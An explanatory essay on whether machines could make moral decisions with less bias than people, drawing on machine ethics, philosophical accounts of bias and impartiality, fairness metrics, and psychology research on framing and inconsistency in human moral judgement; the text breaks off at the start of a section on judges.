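# Could machines make moral decisions with less bias than people, and can values be computed?

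## What is the claim that machines could make moral decisions with less bias?

Machine ethics is the branch of philosophy and computer science that studies how machines ought to behave, rather than how people ought to use them. One of its oldest questions is whether a computer could make moral decisions more impartially than a person. Supporters of the idea point out that tiredness, anger, affection and prejudice all sway human judgement, and that a computer need not have any of them. Critics reply that nobody could put values, or everything relevant to a moral choice, into a form a computer can process.

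*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who woke at 3 a.m. to the news that a car crash had killed a kidney donor. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney, because the odds of a successful transplant were falling. He was groggy, he had no time to look at charts, and he presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

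A computer could have gone through every chart in seconds without fatigue, and its decision would have been free of favouritism unless someone had built it in, deliberately or by accident. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect a properly programmed AI to hold more information than a person, overlook less of it, and avoid confusion and strong emotion, but they say only that AI could reduce bias. The late hour is only part of the problem with human decisions. They observe that members of hospital ethics committees rarely have time to review all the information, listen to some colleagues more readily than others, and can fall into groupthink.

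But the surgeon may have information that the computer lacks. He might know that one patient missed her dialysis appointments last spring because she was nursing her dying father, while the chart shows only that she missed them.

A moral decision is a choice in which the interests or rights of others, or what they deserve, are at stake and bear on what should be done. Choosing who gets a donated kidney is a moral decision, though it depends on working out whose blood type matches the donor's, which is not one itself. People seem to feel the difference. Many react with horror to the idea of AI deciding who lives and who dies, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note, but do not object in the same way to AI that diagnoses disease.

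It is fair to ask whether a computer can "decide" anything at all. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished two senses of the word. In the narrow sense, deciding is just arriving at a course of action, which can be done by tossing a coin. In the broad sense, it includes looking for options, evaluating them, and choosing on that basis. Moor thought computers already decided in the broad sense, and gave the example of a checkers program that looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it played more games. He did not think consciousness was essential, since people make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. Someone could accept all this and still hold that a moral decision requires more than choosing a checkers move does.

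### Three kinds of machine

People on both sides of the debate say "machine" and mean quite different things by it.

The oldest kind is a program of written rules. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that Moor discusses, recommended antibiotics for hospital patients by applying over 200 rules, each pairing a set of conditions with a conclusion. A doctor could ask it how it had reached its advice, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommended therapies acceptable in 75% of cases. If the rules of such a program don't mention a patient's religion or the dying father, neither can directly affect the result.

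A risk score is a number from a statistical formula that estimates how likely an outcome is for a person, such as missing a court date or losing a transplanted kidney. The formula takes a fixed list of recorded facts and weights each by how well it predicted the outcome in past cases. A designer can remove race from the list, though a postcode may carry much of the same information. The score only estimates a likelihood, so someone still has to decide what should follow from a high score.

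Language models are programs that developers train to continue text and usually train further to act as assistants. They have no fixed list of inputs, so the surgeon could type in the story of the dying father, and the model's answer might well change. Details that should not matter, such as a patient's name or the order of two sentences, can also affect the answer. Developers cannot exclude these details by removing an input from a list, so they can only train the model not to react to them and then test whether it still does.

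Evidence about one kind therefore applies poorly to the others. Even if a court's risk formula treated defendants evenly, that would be no reason to trust a chatbot's advice about who should receive a kidney.

### The argument in four steps

The case for the machine comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's moral decisions respond to factors that should not matter.
2. Engineers can build a machine that does not respond to those factors.
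3. The machine can take in every consideration that should matter.
4. So a machine could make moral decisions with less bias than people do.

"Bias" here means a systematic departure from some standard, in one direction, and people can disagree about the standard.

The first premise is empirical. Psychologists can vary the wording of a case, or the group a person in it belongs to, and see whether the verdicts change. The second is also empirical, but it needs a separate test for each kind of machine.

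The argument depends on the third premise more than is obvious, because impartiality is not enough if a decision ignores what matters. A coin satisfies the second premise, since it has no prejudices and never gets tired. But nobody wants a coin toss to decide who gets a kidney when one patient will die within the week and the other can wait a year, because the toss takes no account of that difference.

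The third premise raises a practical question, whether the data contain the relevant facts, and a conceptual one, whether any data, in any format, could contain everything that bears on a moral choice. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) studied a question related to the practical one, whether simple computational models capture the important nuances of how people decide. They interviewed twenty people about their reasoning on who should receive a kidney. The objections that ethics is not computable challenge the third premise, not the first two.

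As worded, the third premise is stronger than the conclusion needs. The conclusion is comparative, so a machine that missed a few considerations could still do better than a half-asleep surgeon who missed more. Whether it does depends on which considerations it misses. If charts tend to leave out the good excuses of poorer patients, who perhaps have less contact with their doctors, then a machine that reads only charts will consistently be biased against those patients, even if its rules contain no prejudice. The premise also has to cover weighting, because a machine could take in every relevant consideration and still give some of them the wrong weight.

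The conclusion leaves open who should make the final decision. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg themselves want the doctor to keep that role and use a program to check the decision.

Three terms come up often in the objections. Morality is codifiable if someone could state it as a finite set of principles that give the right verdict in every case. It is computable if some step-by-step procedure always finishes with the right verdict. Two values are commensurable if one scale can measure both.

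These properties don't always occur together. The principle "do whatever has the best consequences for everyone in the long run" can be stated in one line, yet Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think it is unclear how a computer would get the information to apply it, or whether the calculation would be feasible. A program that always puts saving a life before sparing someone discomfort can rank the two without measuring them on a common scale.

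### Where the claim comes from

The idea of calculating the right answer is much older than the computer. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, set out a procedure for adding up the pleasures and pains that an act would produce. One rates each pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, and by whether more of the same or the opposite will follow. One then repeats this for every person affected and compares the total pleasure with the total pain. Bentham did not expect anyone to do all this before every moral judgement, and he left the units unclear. But his procedure treats a moral decision as a sum, an idea that later critics of computer judgement attacked.

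The best known of those critics was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who in the 1960s wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words back into questions. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and its author, quotes his alarm at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some of them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept." Just Tech's short guide to the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that this objection rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. In his view, deciding is computation and can in the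 end be programmed, while choosing is a product of judgement, which takes in non-mathematical things like emotion.

Moor answered Weizenbaum in 1979. He argued that testing is the way to find out how well a computer makes decisions, and nobody then knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision. He thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone inside it could, and a computer that never has an infection may still be very good at choosing antibiotics.

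A bettor's record is easy to score because each horse either wins or loses. Decisions under what Moor called fuzzy standards, such as a professor's grades, can't be clearly scored as right or wrong, so testing them depends more on the quality of the justifications. Most moral decisions are surely of this sort, which makes it hard to verify that a machine makes them with less bias than a person.

Moor did set one limit, which is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or how to rank them. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that nobody can keep to this limit because values are intertwined with the decisions that computers make. The kidney case suggests she is at least partly right. A program that ranks patients must at some point rank a young mother who joined the waiting list last month against a man of seventy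 who has waited six years. The goal "Promote human life and happiness" does not determine which of them should come first, so either a person sets the priority in advance or the program's weights set it by default.

By the 2000s some researchers had moved from arguing about whether ethics could be computed to trying it. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, wanted to make ethical decision-making "computable, at least to some degree." Their *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes a test on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored each option from −2 (a strong violation) to +2 (strong support) on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, and doing good.

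In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds, knowing that he risks complications that are unlikely to be severe. Accepting his refusal scores +2, −1 and −1 on the three duties, while trying again to persuade him scores −1, +1 and +1. A plain sum in Bentham's manner gives the wrong answer here, because it favors trying again by 1 to 0, whereas the Andersons say medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

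The Andersons' program derived a principle from the ethicists' answers to four cases instead of using a plain sum. Their scheme allowed 18 possible case profiles, and the principle gave the right answer for the other 14. The principle was to challenge the patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose the patient a great benefit. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before.

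The result is neat but small. A person did the hard part before the program ran, by looking at a man refusing a pill because of his faith and writing down "+2". The program received its moral considerations already in numbers, and the third premise is about whether that is possible in general. The Andersons acknowledged that their method needs cases on which ethicists agree, and they thought that machines should probably not act where ethicists disagree.

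The boldest version of the claim came from Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article drawn mainly from his 2009 book, he wrote that he was convinced armed robots can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers can. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It can operate without fear, anger or the wish for revenge. It need not distort new information to fit existing beliefs, an error that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report what they did.

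Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating noncombatants by hitting them or damaging property needlessly. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

All of this supports the first premise, but none of it is about robots, and Arkin had no comparable figures for them. The "daunting problems" he listed included translating the laws of war into something a machine can reason with and telling combatants from civilians. Both are parts of the third premise. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether the effort would succeed.

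The main reply to Arkin is that although fear and anger distort a soldier's judgement, a soldier who has felt fear can also recognise it in other people. If a frightened mother runs shouting after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, he can see at once what is going on. Critics doubt that a machine without feelings would. If they are right, taking emotion out of the machine supports the second premise but weakens the third. Moor's point about outsiders counts against the critics, because a machine might learn to recognise fear without feeling it, though this needs to be tested.

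Arkin suggested that a robot that made a mistake in war could learn to avoid similar situations. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* replies that few battlefield situations are identical, and asks how many atrocities one robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to learn from.

Other opponents argue that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, however well they perform. *Robots and Respect* finds the basis for this view weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

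## What counts as bias in a moral decision?

The word "bias" comes from lawn bowls. In an extract from *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly explains that makers weighted one side of the ball, usually with lead, so that it would curve instead of rolling straight. The curve is a deviation only when compared with a straight path, and Kelly thinks most talk of bias also assumes a standard for comparison. He defines bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness."

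Kishore (2024), in *Thomas Kelly. Bias*, gives the example of an Uber driver who cancels every booking from a Black woman and accepts everyone else's. A driver who cancelled at random would be unreliable but not biased, because his cancellations would have no pattern. The norm the biased driver violates must be genuine and not just local custom, so he would still be biased in a city where every other driver did the same.

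If Kelly is right, anyone who calls a decision biased is also claiming something about how it should have gone. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a series of decisions and still disagree about whether the decisions were biased.

Some philosophers think bias can be defined without a standard. In *Varieties of Bias*, Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) defends a "functional" account, in which a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. Human vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above, which is why a shaded circle on flat paper can look like a bump. This assumption is usually correct, and we wouldn't want to lose it. Learning programs also need assumptions to generalize from old cases to new ones.

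In that sense, though, nobody should want an unbiased machine, because it could not learn anything. People who hope for a less biased judge want fewer bad biases. Johnson accepts that her account needs a further theory to separate the bad from the good, and such a theory seems to need a standard. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) argues, against Johnson, that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as gaps in the evidence.

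A more awkward objection is that Kelly's definition covers too much. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* gives the example of a basketball referee who always blames the attacking player for a collision, even when the defender has stepped into his path, and treats both teams the same way. The referee systematically departs from the rules, but he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly responds to similar cases by saying that he wants to capture the important notion in the area, even if it differs from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

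The ambiguity of "bias" matters for machines. A program that added a year to every prison sentence would be biased in the statistical sense, but it would not favour anyone, and favouritism is what most people fear from a biased judge.

### Three standards

People who compare machine and human decisions use at least three standards. They check whether a decision matches the correct answer, whether it follows the decider's own principles, and whether it stays the same (invariance) when only a feature that should not matter changes.

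Johnson's example shows how they differ. Mary applies to graduate school in mathematics, and four evaluators reject her. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract thinking. Ms. O believes in equality, but Mary seems less suitable to her, for reasons she doesn't state and couldn't defend if questioned. MatGPT is a program trained on records of which past students had successful careers. Dr. R looks only at standardised test scores and avoids any information about gender.

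If Mary and other women like her would have done well, all four evaluators are biased by the standard of the correct answer. Of the three standards, only this one lets us measure the size and direction of a bias. It is also the hardest to apply, because the correct answer has to come from somewhere other than the evaluator, and no one can look up who deserved a donated kidney.

Philosophers have tried to fill that gap with an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed, impartial and consistent. On this view, the correct answer is whatever she would decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), revised in September 2026, explains the difficulty of defining her. If the definition includes wisdom, people who lack wisdom can't work out what she would decide. If it includes always judging correctly, the theory is circular. A less demanding definition leaves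 questions open, such as whether she should be loyal to her own country.

A biased process can also produce a correct answer. Public Discourse (2023) describes a pollster who interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city. Without his knowing it, the city matches the whole country, so his results are accurate. Similarly, a racist judge who convicts every defendant of one race will be right about the guilty ones, and his bias shows only when the defendant is innocent.

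Judging a decision by the decider's own principles does not require a correct answer. Ms. O fails this standard because she professes equality but does not practise it. The standard's great weakness is that Mr. T passes, because he does exactly what his books recommend. For a machine, the useful test is whether its decisions match the principles its makers announced. Someone else needs to check a person's decisions because, as Johnson notes, people measure their own conduct against their own norms and tend to find that it fits, while they judge others by norms those others may not share.

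Invariance is the easiest standard to test. A tester can send Mary's file out twice, once under a man's name, and see whether the answer changes. The tester doesn't need to know whether Mary deserved a place or what the evaluator believes. Mr. T and Ms. O would presumably both fail. The test is based on the old rule of treating like cases alike, which Kelly calls symmetry.

But Dr. R passes because he never sees the name, so changing it makes no difference to him. Suppose women in his country have less access to test preparation and so score lower. Johnson argues that Dr. R is then biased against women despite his precautions, because the test score works as a proxy for gender. Kelly, in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, also holds that a person's social environment can make them biased even if their thinking works perfectly. A machine could likewise be biased even if it processes its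 data faultlessly.

Mistreating everyone equally would also pass a test that swaps one person for another. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites a football player's remark that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone on the team the same, like dogs. Swapping one player for another would not reveal the mistreatment.

The tester must also know which features should not matter, and this is not always obvious. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores gender can overstate the danger women pose. Such a formula would pass an invariance test for gender but still be biased against women by the standard of the correct answer.

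### Favouring one's own child

Public Discourse describes a hypothetical mother at a swimming pool who can save only one of two drowning children, her daughter Tina or a stranger's son, Tony. She saves Tony and explains that his prospects were better and that she had suppressed her implicit bias. Most people would find this callous. If she had been the lifeguard, with a duty to protect everyone in the pool equally, they would see the same choice as tragic but not callous.

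A lifeguard should not care whose child is drowning, but a mother should care a great deal. A test of whether the decision changes with whose child it is would detect a real bias in a lifeguard, but it would also count against any normal parent. Judging the mother by her own principles works no better, because the mother who saved Tony lived up to hers.

According to the philosopher Bernard Gert, a person is impartial only in a certain respect and towards a certain group, if their actions in that respect don't depend on which of its members benefit or suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial between the candidates, whom she compares on merit, and between her children, whom she cares for equally without thinking of merit, while preferring her own children to everyone else's.

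Brad Hooker, another philosopher, thinks that even this partiality has an impartial basis. An impartial principle could justify a rule that parents look after their own children, and officials could then apply that rule impartially. A mother who followed the rule would not be biased, but a social worker who enforced it against strangers and excused her friends would be. Children seem to need sustained attention from particular people to flourish, as Antony (2022) points out, so someone who cared equally about every child would want most parents to favour their own. Partialists reply that a parent's duty doesn't depend on any such justification, though both sides can agree that the mother should have saved Tina.

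Impartiality can also be wrong. A father who has promised an heirloom to his son Phil should not toss a coin between Phil and his brother Bill, even though a toss would be fair to both. Public Discourse also describes a referee whose family will die unless he fixes a basketball final. Fixing the game would be biased under the rules of the sport, but it would be the right thing to do.

Whether a machine should ignore family ties depends on its role. A program that allocates kidneys for a hospital should ignore them, as a lifeguard should. An assistant that advises a mother about her own child would serve her badly if it did the same.

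### Bias and noise

Even when everyone agrees on the correct answer, a judgement can be wrong without being biased. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgement to target shooting. A team is biased if its shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent, and noisy if its shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye. A court is noisy when the sentence for the same crime depends on which judge is sitting. A judge who is always harsh is individually biased, but differences between harsh and lenient judges make the court noisy.

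The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Evan Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that a simple equation connects the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A decision's error is its difference from the correct answer. Bias is the average error, noise is the standard deviation of the errors, and the mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. The mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared because each error is the bias, *b*, plus that decision's own deviation from it, *d*. The square of each error is therefore *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The deviations average out to zero, so the middle term disappears from the mean, leaving *b*² plus the average of *d*², which is the noise squared.

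Suppose the right sentence for some offence is 4 years. The judges in a court give 5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so their bias is 1 year and their mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. A machine that always gives 5.5 years has a larger bias, 1.5 years, but no noise, so its mean squared error is only 2.25. A consistent machine can still do worse than the judges if its bias is large enough. If it always gave 6.5 years, its mean squared error would be 6.25.

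A machine could therefore make better decisions than people without being less biased, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

Squaring the errors involves a moral judgement, because it treats a year too many as just as bad as a year too few. Over 100 defendants, the machine's 5.5-year sentences would total 550 years, compared with about 500 from the judges and 400 if every sentence were right. Anyone who thinks it is much worse to punish too harshly than too leniently might prefer the noisy judges.

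On the other hand, a constant error is easy to fix once someone knows its size. If the machine is 1.5 years too harsh, they can subtract 1.5 years from every sentence, but no such subtraction would remove the scatter in the judges' sentences. The difficulty is detecting the error in the first place. Kahneman and colleagues point out that someone looking at the back of a target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can see whether the shots are scattered but not whether a tight cluster is in the right place. Moral decisions are mostly like this. Researchers can measure how much judges disagree without knowing the just sentence, but they would need to know it to detect that a machine gives the same unjust sentence every time.

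Noise also depends on a standard, since Kahneman defines it as *unwanted* variability, and nobody wants all film critics to agree. American judges did not all want to agree either. Congress provided for federal sentencing guidelines in a 1984 law, and they took effect in 1987 and became merely advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its old level and the judges were happier. Sometimes people even want variability. If two patients have exactly equal claims to a kidney, a hospital might reasonably toss a coin. Always choosing the patient whose name comes first alphabetically would remove the variability without improving the decision.

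### Fairness standards that conflict

Knowing the correct answers doesn't settle whether a system is biased against a group. Suppose a court uses a score to flag people likely to reoffend in two groups of 100, and later learns who did.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People with a flag | 50 | 20 |
| People with a flag who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| People with a flag who do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
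| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders with a flag | 80% | 80% |
| Share of harmless people with a flag | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A defender of the score can correctly say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, because 80% of the people flagged in each group reoffend. A harmless member of group A can reply, also correctly, that he was four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B.

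The court could try to equalise the wrongful flags by using a different score, one that flags 80% of reoffenders and 10% of harmless people in each group. In group A, it would flag 40 reoffenders and 5 harmless people, so 89% of its flags would be right. In group B, it would flag 16 reoffenders and 8 harmless people, so only 67% would be right. Members of group B could then complain that the court gives a flag the same weight in both groups, even though it is less reliable in theirs.

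The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this is not bad luck. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The share of harmless people with a flag is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

With *v* and *t* both at 0.8, the rate of wrongful flags is 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 20% for group A and 5% for group B. If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but reoffend at different rates (*p*), their rates of wrongful flags must also differ. The exceptions are a score whose flags are never wrong, which has a rate of zero in both groups, and a score that flags nobody, which is useless.

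Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. Their first condition was calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each group. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend to have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

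A human judge who classified the same people as dangerous or safe would face the same arithmetic problem, but perhaps nobody would notice, because judges don't usually write down a number.

Somebody also has to decide what probability of reoffending counts as "high risk". With a lower threshold the court flags more harmless people, and with a higher one it misses more reoffenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice "a normative rather than an empirical matter." The choice between fairness measures also seems normative, and it may depend on what a flag leads to. Wrongful flags look like the more serious problem when the consequence is prison, but they matter much less if a flag only brings an offer of job training.

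### Is removing a bias neutral?

If calling something biased requires a standard, so does trying to remove the bias. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make this argument against researchers who try to rid language models of human quirks of reasoning. The article reports no new experiment.

Framing is one example of a cognitive bias. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, though the two are the same. Dentella and colleagues argue that efforts to remove such biases rest on two doubtful assumptions, one of which is that the biases do no good. Mental shortcuts often work well. A doctor may choose the hopeful wording because the alternatives to the treatment are worse, so a patient who responds to the wording may be picking up real information.

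They also reject the assumption that a model without the bias would be neutral. They describe a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction would carry on and hit the three, which is hardly neutral. Engineers who correct the bias make the car turn, and that isn't neutral either, because they have chosen who gets hit. (Whether a preference for inaction is a bias at all is disputed.)

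Someone who wants to keep only the biases that work well in practice must first decide which outcomes are good, and people across the world who use the same model will not agree on that.

Dentella and colleagues are right about correction. A model is invariant if it gives the same answer to both descriptions of the treatment, whether it recommends the treatment both times or advises against it both times. An engineer who trains the model towards one of these answers is judging how much risk a patient should accept.

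Some choices about what counts as bias are less contestable than others. Hardly anyone would defend giving a defendant a longer sentence because his skin is darker, and Dentella and colleagues themselves report broad consensus that developers should remove social stereotypes from AI systems. A program that ignores skin colour still applies a value, equality before the law, but almost everybody shares it. That agreement is enough for a court to start testing whether changing a defendant's skin colour changes the sentence.

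People who agree that skin colour should not affect sentencing can still disagree about what else counts as bias. Criminal risk scores already leave out race, but they typically include age, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones. Removing age would make the predictions less accurate if younger people do reoffend more. Kishore mentions another approach, in which developers of a program for allocating health care deliberately add a bias to its training data to offset an existing racial bias. That may mean treating patients differently by race to make the results fairer, and people can disagree about whether this corrects bias or is another case of it.

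## How biased and inconsistent are people's moral decisions?

Psychologists have run many invariance tests on people's moral decisions, and some of the best known change only the wording of a case.

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same two options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

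Famous experiments tend to have unusually large effects. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive and a negative wording of the same moral case. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, meaning the two groups' averages differed by half a standard deviation. An effect of that size would turn an even split on a yes-or-no question under one wording into a split of roughly 70% to 30% under the other. The effect was about as large when no lives were at stake.

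But journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect. When McDonald and colleagues plotted the results, small studies with small effects were mostly missing, and a suspicious number of results fell at the threshold of statistical significance. They estimated what 93 missing results would have been and added them, which lowered the average to *d* = 0.22. In the evenly split example, an effect of that size would move the 50% to just under 60%. The correction involves guesswork about the missing studies, but the true effect of wording is probably closer to this estimate than to the gap between 72% and 22%.

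The order of the questions can also affect people's moral judgments. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) describes an experiment about Nick, who lies about a defect to sell his car to Kathy. Participants judged the lie three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who started with the stranger, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend.

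Demaree-Cotton finds this fairly reassuring. The difference is 22 percentage points, so she infers that 78% of people would have given the same verdict in either order. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their minds. The 22% is only the minimum share who would. If 30 people in 100 would change in one direction and 8 in the other, the groups would still differ by 22 points, although 38 people would have changed.

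To count how many people change their judgment, researchers have to give each person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Moral judgments can also reverse when people compare cases side by side. Sager, in *Moral preference reversals*, reports six studies with 719 participants. People who judged one act at a time thought it worse to kill someone directly to save many others than to kill someone indirectly to save a few. When they saw both acts together, they thought the opposite.

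### The same question a week later

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated them about a week later with only the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About half of the answers changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. A little over half of the participants switched sides in this way on at least one dilemma.

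Changing an answer would be to people's credit if they had thought the dilemma over and found better reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of that by asking the same people a third time. Those who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again, which isn't what you would expect if they had carefully reconsidered it. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing a case, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

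This looks like noise, since the changes had no consistent direction. Some of it may come from the survey. Participants earned a dollar each time, and a person who answers 3 one week and 5 the next may not have been thinking very hard. The same person might be much more consistent in a real decision about whether to sacrifice someone.

### Do philosophers do better?

Some philosophers replied to the early experiments that laypeople's mistakes are not evidence about experts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the "expertise defense". Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups.

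They then gave the philosophers a better chance to show their expertise. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read about a runaway boxcar heading for five people. In one case, someone flips a switch that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In another, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. (Some participants read about a trapdoor instead of a push.)

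On a scale where 7 was extremely bad, flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Pushing the hiker scored 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The order affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two acts, with 24% rating them equally when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first.

The philosophers were no less sensitive to wording than the other academics. In versions of the disease problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32% when the options mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

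Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to reflect, to consider other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long as the others, but the effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. The researchers said this surprised them.

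One of their earlier results did not replicate. In 2012, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed the general principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. After one order 62% endorsed it, and after the other 46% did. In the second study the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on particular cases is much stronger than the evidence that it affects which principles they endorse.

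Some of this may not be a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The two wordings would then describe different outcomes, and it could be reasonable to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have had the same effect on the second problem participants saw, since the wording was the same. But answers to the second problem were closer to an even split.

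People may instead have several moral intuitions that conflict but are each quite stable, as The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests. Someone may always believe that five deaths are worse than one and that it is wrong to use a person as a tool. The order in which she sees the cases would then affect which belief she thinks of first. She would be less erratic than she appears in the experiments, but her verdict would still depend on the order of the cases, which shouldn't matter.

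### Harm by action and harm by silence

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) found that people often judged a harmful action to be worse than a harmful omission, even when the motive, intention and result were the same. In one pair of cases, a tennis player named John thinks he can beat Ivan Lendl only if Lendl is ill, and he knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while Lendl orders it. FORRT's entry for the paper in a database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the finding, which succeeded in 2020 with 313 participants and effects of *d* = 0.45 or more.

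This is a bias only by some standards. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and anyone who applied that principle consistently would give these answers. Spranca and colleagues found that people who gave them tended to believe that omissions don't cause outcomes, but philosophers also disagree about whether omissions do.

A stricter test rewords the case so that doing nothing has the opposite result. Suppose someone says a doctor should not switch off a patient's ventilator. In the reworded case, the ventilator will switch itself off unless the doctor presses a button, and the same person says the doctor should not press it. The patient lives in the first case and dies in the second only because of how the ventilator was set. Those two answers are much harder to defend together, unless the person can explain why the setting matters.

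### Judges with real cases

Unlike a careless survey answer, a judge's ruling can send someone to prison or back to a country they fled. Judges are usually hard to compare because one may see more serious cases than another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge can also notice things that never enter the records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But if a court assigns its cases at random, these differences should average out over many cases.

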